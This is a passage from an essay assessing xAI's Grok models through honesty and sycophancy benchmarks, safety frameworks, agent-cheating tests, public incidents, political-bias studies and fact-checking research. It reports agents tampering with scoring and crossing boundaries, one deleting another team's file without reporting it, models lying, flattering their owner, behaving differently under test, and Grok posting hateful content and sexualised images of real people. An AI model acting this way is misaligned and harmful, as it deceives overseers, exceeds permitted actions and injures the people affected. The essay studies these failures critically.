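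xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing lies, yet that model lied more often on MASK than Grok 4 had. For Grok 4.20, xAI used a second model to judge how bad each piece of behaviour was and reduced the reward to match. That might teach a model not to lie, or only not to lie in ways the judge notices. The most recent figures come from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

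| Model | Card dated | Dishonesty | Sycophancy | Honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | 43% | 7% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with / without reasoning | Sept 2025 | 47% / 63% | 10% / 13% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with / without reasoning | Nov 2025 | 49% / 46% | 19% / 23% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, one agent / several | Apr 2026 | 27% / not tested | 4% / 3% | "Modified" MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | 0.01% | MASK-Rectified |
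| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 1.90% | 0.04% | MASK-Rectified |

The sharp fall at the bottom of the table is hard to interpret because the test changed. MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The change is reasonable, since playing a role isn't lying, but role-play is a common way to pressure a model, so the new rule could exclude many of the answers that the older test counted as lies. xAI hasn't published scores for the earlier models under the new rules. Grok 4.20 was also tested on a modified version, and xAI set its result beside Grok 4's old score without explaining the modification. Among the newest models, only Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 can be compared cleanly, and dishonesty rose from the first to the second.

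The sycophancy test changed as well. In the earlier cards, xAI tested whether the model gives in when a user suggests a wrong answer, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. The last two cards use an internal test of the same kind. For Grok 4.20, xAI added a subtler test, in which two users ask the same question but reveal opposite beliefs, such as whether aliens are real. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4. So Grok had become better at resisting plain errors, but no better at giving believers and sceptics the same answer. xAI left this test out of the next two cards.

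Grok's record on accuracy is decent. Grok 4.20's stated confidence matched its real success rate on very hard questions much better than Grok 4's had. In xAI's own test, Grok 4.6's rate of made-up claims was 1.7%, compared with 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

### A rule that half the answers could break

In August 2025, xAI published a risk-management framework that required a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark to be below 1 in 2 before release (xAI, 2025). This was the framework's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of an AI.

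AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is slightly overstated, because an AI that lies readily would be harder to supervise. But a model could score perfectly on MASK and still have a dangerous goal, if nobody asked about the goal or if the model recognised the test. xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The limit was also loose. A company whose purpose is truth-seeking was prepared to release a model that lied on 49% of the questions, which is exactly the rate Grok 4.1 recorded.

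xAI didn't keep to the limit either. A postscript to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model released about a week after the framework, scored 71.9%. xAI argued that this wasn't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, was over the limit too.

xAI kept the 1-in-2 rule in its December 2025 framework. The June 2026 version from xAI has no numerical limit on dishonesty and doesn't mention MASK, and the Grok 4.5 card calls the score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". By then Grok was scoring far below the old limit, so xAI doesn't seem to have dropped it to get a failing model out. But a future model that lied more would no longer break any published rule.

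xAI has sometimes published its safety reports late. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other leading companies normally publish one with a new model. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, made the same complaint about Grok 4.5, though that card came only six days after the launch.

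xAI also reportedly lost its safety staff in early 2026, around the time when Mowshowitz was writing about "safety, or the lack thereof" at the company. Musk's reported reply was that safety is everyone's job. There is something to this, since a safety department that nobody listens to is not much use. But somebody has to run the tests and be willing to hold up a launch, and engineers with a deadline have good reasons to leave that to someone else.

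### Half the time, it cheats

The best recent evidence comes from outside xAI. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

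Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Of the 20 models, only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok.

One of Faisal's examples bears directly on Musk's idea that reality is the best verifier. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report what it had done. The agent would have passed a physical check of the disk, because the space was free. Only someone who knew what the user wanted would have recognized the failure.

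The test doesn't measure curiosity, and a low score wouldn't prove that a model had good goals, since the model might behave well only because it suspected a test. A high score is more informative, because other companies have reduced cheating on these tasks to a few per cent or less and xAI hasn't. Cheating may also lead to other misbehaviour. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

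## What has Grok's behaviour in public shown?

xAI's own tests leave out the setting in which most people meet Grok. On X, the social network that used to be Twitter, users can tag the chatbot under a post and it replies in public. Musk owns the site, reads some of the replies, and often complains about the ones he dislikes.

### Two changes that nobody approved

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk had played no part, and that the company removed it once people complained. Babuschkin thought this showed that the system worked,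 because users could read the prompt and object. He was partly right, but the system had also allowed one employee to change a public chatbot's instructions without approval.

Without that line, Grok readily criticised its owner. When Nolan asked, it answered that "Elon Musk amplifies disinformation". By April it had softened such answers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), although xAI said it hadn't changed the prompt again. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as further training. This is only a suspicion, since companies retrain models for many reasons, but a published prompt would not reveal such a change.

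On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about other things, including a picture of a dog and a baseball player's performance. Musk had earlier made the unfounded claim that South Africa's leaders were "openly pushing for genocide" of white people, as Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* noted. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said in a statement carried by IT-Online had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI admitted that whoever made the change had got around its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

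The next day Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. xAI restored the old prompt, began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. By 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for both subjects.

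### Sixteen hours in July

In June 2025, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Political Wire's *Musk’s AI Model Updated to Be More ‘Politically Incorrect’* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Grok told a user soon afterwards that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

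On 8 July Grok went much further. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to dealing with supposed anti-white hatred, it chose Adolf Hitler, "no question", PolitiFact reported. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", after a villain in an old video game.

Many people blamed the "politically incorrect" line, including Yudkowsky and Soares, who note that it also required such claims to be well substantiated. xAI blamed three other lines. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the company said it found them through ablations (removing parts of the prompt to see what changes). One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, they led Grok to join in when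 a thread already contained hate speech.

xAI's apology, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), said that an update containing outdated code had been active for 16 hours, and that the underlying language model was not the cause. The company deleted that code. It also withdrew the "politically incorrect" line but restored it on 15 July, so it apparently believed its own diagnosis.

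The diagnosis is plausible but not very reassuring. Two of the three lines were instructions for Grok to fit in with the people around it, which has little to do with truth. A truth-seeking model shouldn't have praised Hitler just because it was told to match the tone of a thread. Musk himself said Grok had been "too eager to please".

### Checking with the owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Within days Willison had shown that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject, a finding that Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the real "smoking gun" of that week. When a user asked for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine, Grok looked up Musk's views and answered "Israel".

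Willison found no instruction telling Grok to do this. He thought it had probably reasoned that Musk's opinion was relevant because xAI made Grok and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and added an instruction for Grok to form its own view, independently of what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. If that explanation is right, nobody asked for the behaviour, but it is an especially bad habit for an AI meant to seek the truth.

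In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It called him "the single greatest person in modern history" and said he would be a better film star than Tom Cruise and a better communist than Stalin, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. When people doubted its claims about his fitness, it listed the martial arts he had trained in, MobileSyrup (2025) reported. Many of the posts then disappeared. On 20 November Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", or questions designed to trick the model, had manipulated Grok. Engadget pointed out that he didn't explain how such straightforward questions could be adversarial. The sycophancy tests in xAI's model cards don't cover flattery of Musk.

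### How far to the right is it?

The New York Times measured the effect of the 2025 prompt changes by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok. Reporters used xAI's developer interface and added the system prompts that xAI had used on X at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times's summary in FlowingData (2025).

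One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May prompt, Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents, though the evidence had hardly changed in the seven weeks between the two prompts. A version of Grok for businesses, without the instructions used on X, gave more neutral answers.

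Tests usually place Grok further right than the other major chatbots, but often still left of centre. *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published by Promptfoo in July 2025, used 2,500 political statements and found every model left of centre, with Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times and using the most common answer. On the 62-question Political Compass Test, Grok had moved clearly to the right since earlier testing, but a Pew Research Center quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

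In June 2026 the Washington Post got similar results when it asked each model questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and required 30-word answers. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers were wholly left-leaning, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. On trans rights, Grok gave only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's, and The Decoder suspects deliberate tuning.

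*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios that press them to take a side. Other AI models scored the answers from -100 (right) to +100 (left). Grok averaged -8, and the rest averaged between +25 and +39. Grok's answers varied so much that its average isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. But zero may be the wrong midpoint, because the judges gave +15.5 to a control answer meant to be balanced. Measured from +15.5, Grok is about 23 points to the right, as far as the most left-leaning model is to the left.

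Grok's best result comes from a test by Anthropic, a rival company. Anthropic gave models pairs of requests that approached the same topic from the left and from the right, and scored how well they engaged with opposing views. Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, against 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% for Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported Anthropic's admission that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. The test measures whether a model treats each side fairly, and a model could score well on that and still favour one side when someone asks it to choose.

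In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok even picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

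Much of that seems to come from Grok's searches, which turned up posts on X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. Without access to the web, it declined to choose 27 times out of 30, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Begeek adds that the researchers found extra, hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. Few voters would phrase the question this way, and OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, but it is still hard to call either model neutral.

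### What Musk asked for

Musk has been fairly open about the changes he wants. When Grok cited Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that he has sued, he told it, "Your sourcing is terrible." On 10 July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for an "idiotic response", Latin Times reported. He said he would fix it in the morning. The next day, according to Brookings, Grok instead named low birth rates, which Musk has worried about for years. He blamed the internet for some of the problem, writing in a post quoted by Maginative that the left produces more bad text than the right.

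In 2023 Musk suggested that, on matters of opinion, an AI should say which answers follow from which starting beliefs, but by 2026 he was praising blunt answers. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports that he called Grok 4.20 "BASED" because it alone gave a flat "No" when asked if America is on stolen land. Miller also describes a post in which chatbots had to answer yes or no when asked if Trump was right to attack Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini wouldn't give a simple answer. People can agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree on that question, so a one-word answer is no more truthful than a longer one.

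### "Is this true?"

Grok is also useful for checking posts on X, which people constantly ask it to do. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time. The gap is modest, since the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. In later figures from the same research group, based on 188 posts, the rates were 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among fact-checkers. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which would be unlikely if Grok's ratings had been designed to please Musk. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate.

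In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at requests for Grok to fact-check posts in January and February 2026. Of the posts Grok judged true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it wasn't simply confirming users' doubts. Perplexity agreed with about four-fifths of a sample of these verdicts. But only 30% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, and most referred vaguely to reports or searches.

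Grok does worse with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its replies during the June 2025 conflict, when X was full of AI-generated footage and recycled videos. It found that Grok had trouble analysing fake visuals and even verifying facts that others had already confirmed.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended Grok in December 2025. He thought it had made X friendlier to the truth, because people who expect it to confirm a wild political belief often find that it won't. The fact-checking studies give this view some support. So does Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which notes that Grok has often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues.

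Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with articles written by its model, has a weaker record on sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis, in *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that it cites the conspiracy site InfoWars and the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront without warning readers that they are unreliable. It also cites Musk's X account 186 times, compared with 49 on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos, in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), compared 1,614 politicians' biographies on the two sites. They found that Grokipedia places the most conservative politicians further right than Wikipedia does and the most liberal ones further left, so it doesn't simply favour Musk's side. They detected no extra help for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily. They suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice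 of their supporters.

### Harm without deception

Truth-seeking would not have prevented Grok's worst scandal. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted the results. The users knew the images were fake, and the people in them suffered whether or not anyone was fooled. Bloomberg (2026) reported on 7 January that Grok had generated thousands of these images an hour. Masnick and Bode recount on Techdirt that Musk at first treated the trend as a joke and replied "perfect" to a picture of himself in a bikini. He later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several users, and a number of people have sued xAI. On 1 December 2026 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk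 and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026), the complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children living in the state and that the companies ignored years of warnings.

### Poor control or an owner's hand?

Yudkowsky and Soares treat Grok's MechaHitler posts as a public failure of Musk's plan. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they note that Musk complained that Grok's problems were too deep for a system prompt to fix and hoped to solve them by training on cleaner data. They doubt this will work. Techdirt and The Decoder see Musk as pushing Grok towards his own opinions.

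The birth-rate answer and the Times's results are consistent with an owner steering Grok. After xAI changed the instructions, most answers moved the way Musk wanted. The February instruction fits too, if someone wrote it to please him. In these cases xAI had quite a lot of control over what Grok said, and the problem was how people at the company used that control.

MechaHitler and the searches for Musk's opinions fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view better, since xAI presumably wanted neither. It also wouldn't have wanted a third of the answers to move left while it was pushing Grok to the right. The "white genocide" replies were partly intended, since somebody planted a political message on purpose but probably didn't mean it to appear under a picture of a dog. The flattery is hard to classify because xAI hasn't explained it.

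This evidence leaves open whether anyone can engineer an AI's desires. xAI instructed Grok in its prompt to match the tone of a thread, and Grok did, which is better evidence of careless instructions than of the limits of training. Other companies' agents cheat far less than Grok in Gray Swan's tests, so some of the problem may be specific to xAI. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, so the problem isn't limited to xAI.

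Several of the failures seem to come from the same tendency to agree with the people around it. Grok copied the tone of a hateful thread and the opinions of its owner, and on Grokipedia it may copy the voice of each politician's fans. This is a bad start for an AI that is meant to put truth above everything else.

Even so, Grok's failures are weak evidence about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can't conclude much from MechaHitler either, since they don't expect a chatbot's training to determine a far smarter successor's goals. But the failures are more informative than perfect behaviour would have been, which would be little comfort because Grok has never had the power to do anything drastic. If a company can't reliably stop its chatbot from praising Hitler, people have reason to doubt that it can manage something much harder.

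Grok's public record is better evidence about the people in charge of it than about whether a curious AI would be safe. Musk's claim depends on those people giving the AI a goal of understanding and then leaving it alone when they dislike its conclusions. When Grok gave an answer about political violence that the research supported, Musk promised to change it.

xAI could also undo its mistakes. The July update was active for only 16 hours, because people could see what Grok was posting and the company could switch the code off. Musk doesn't expect anyone to be able to do that with a superintelligence.
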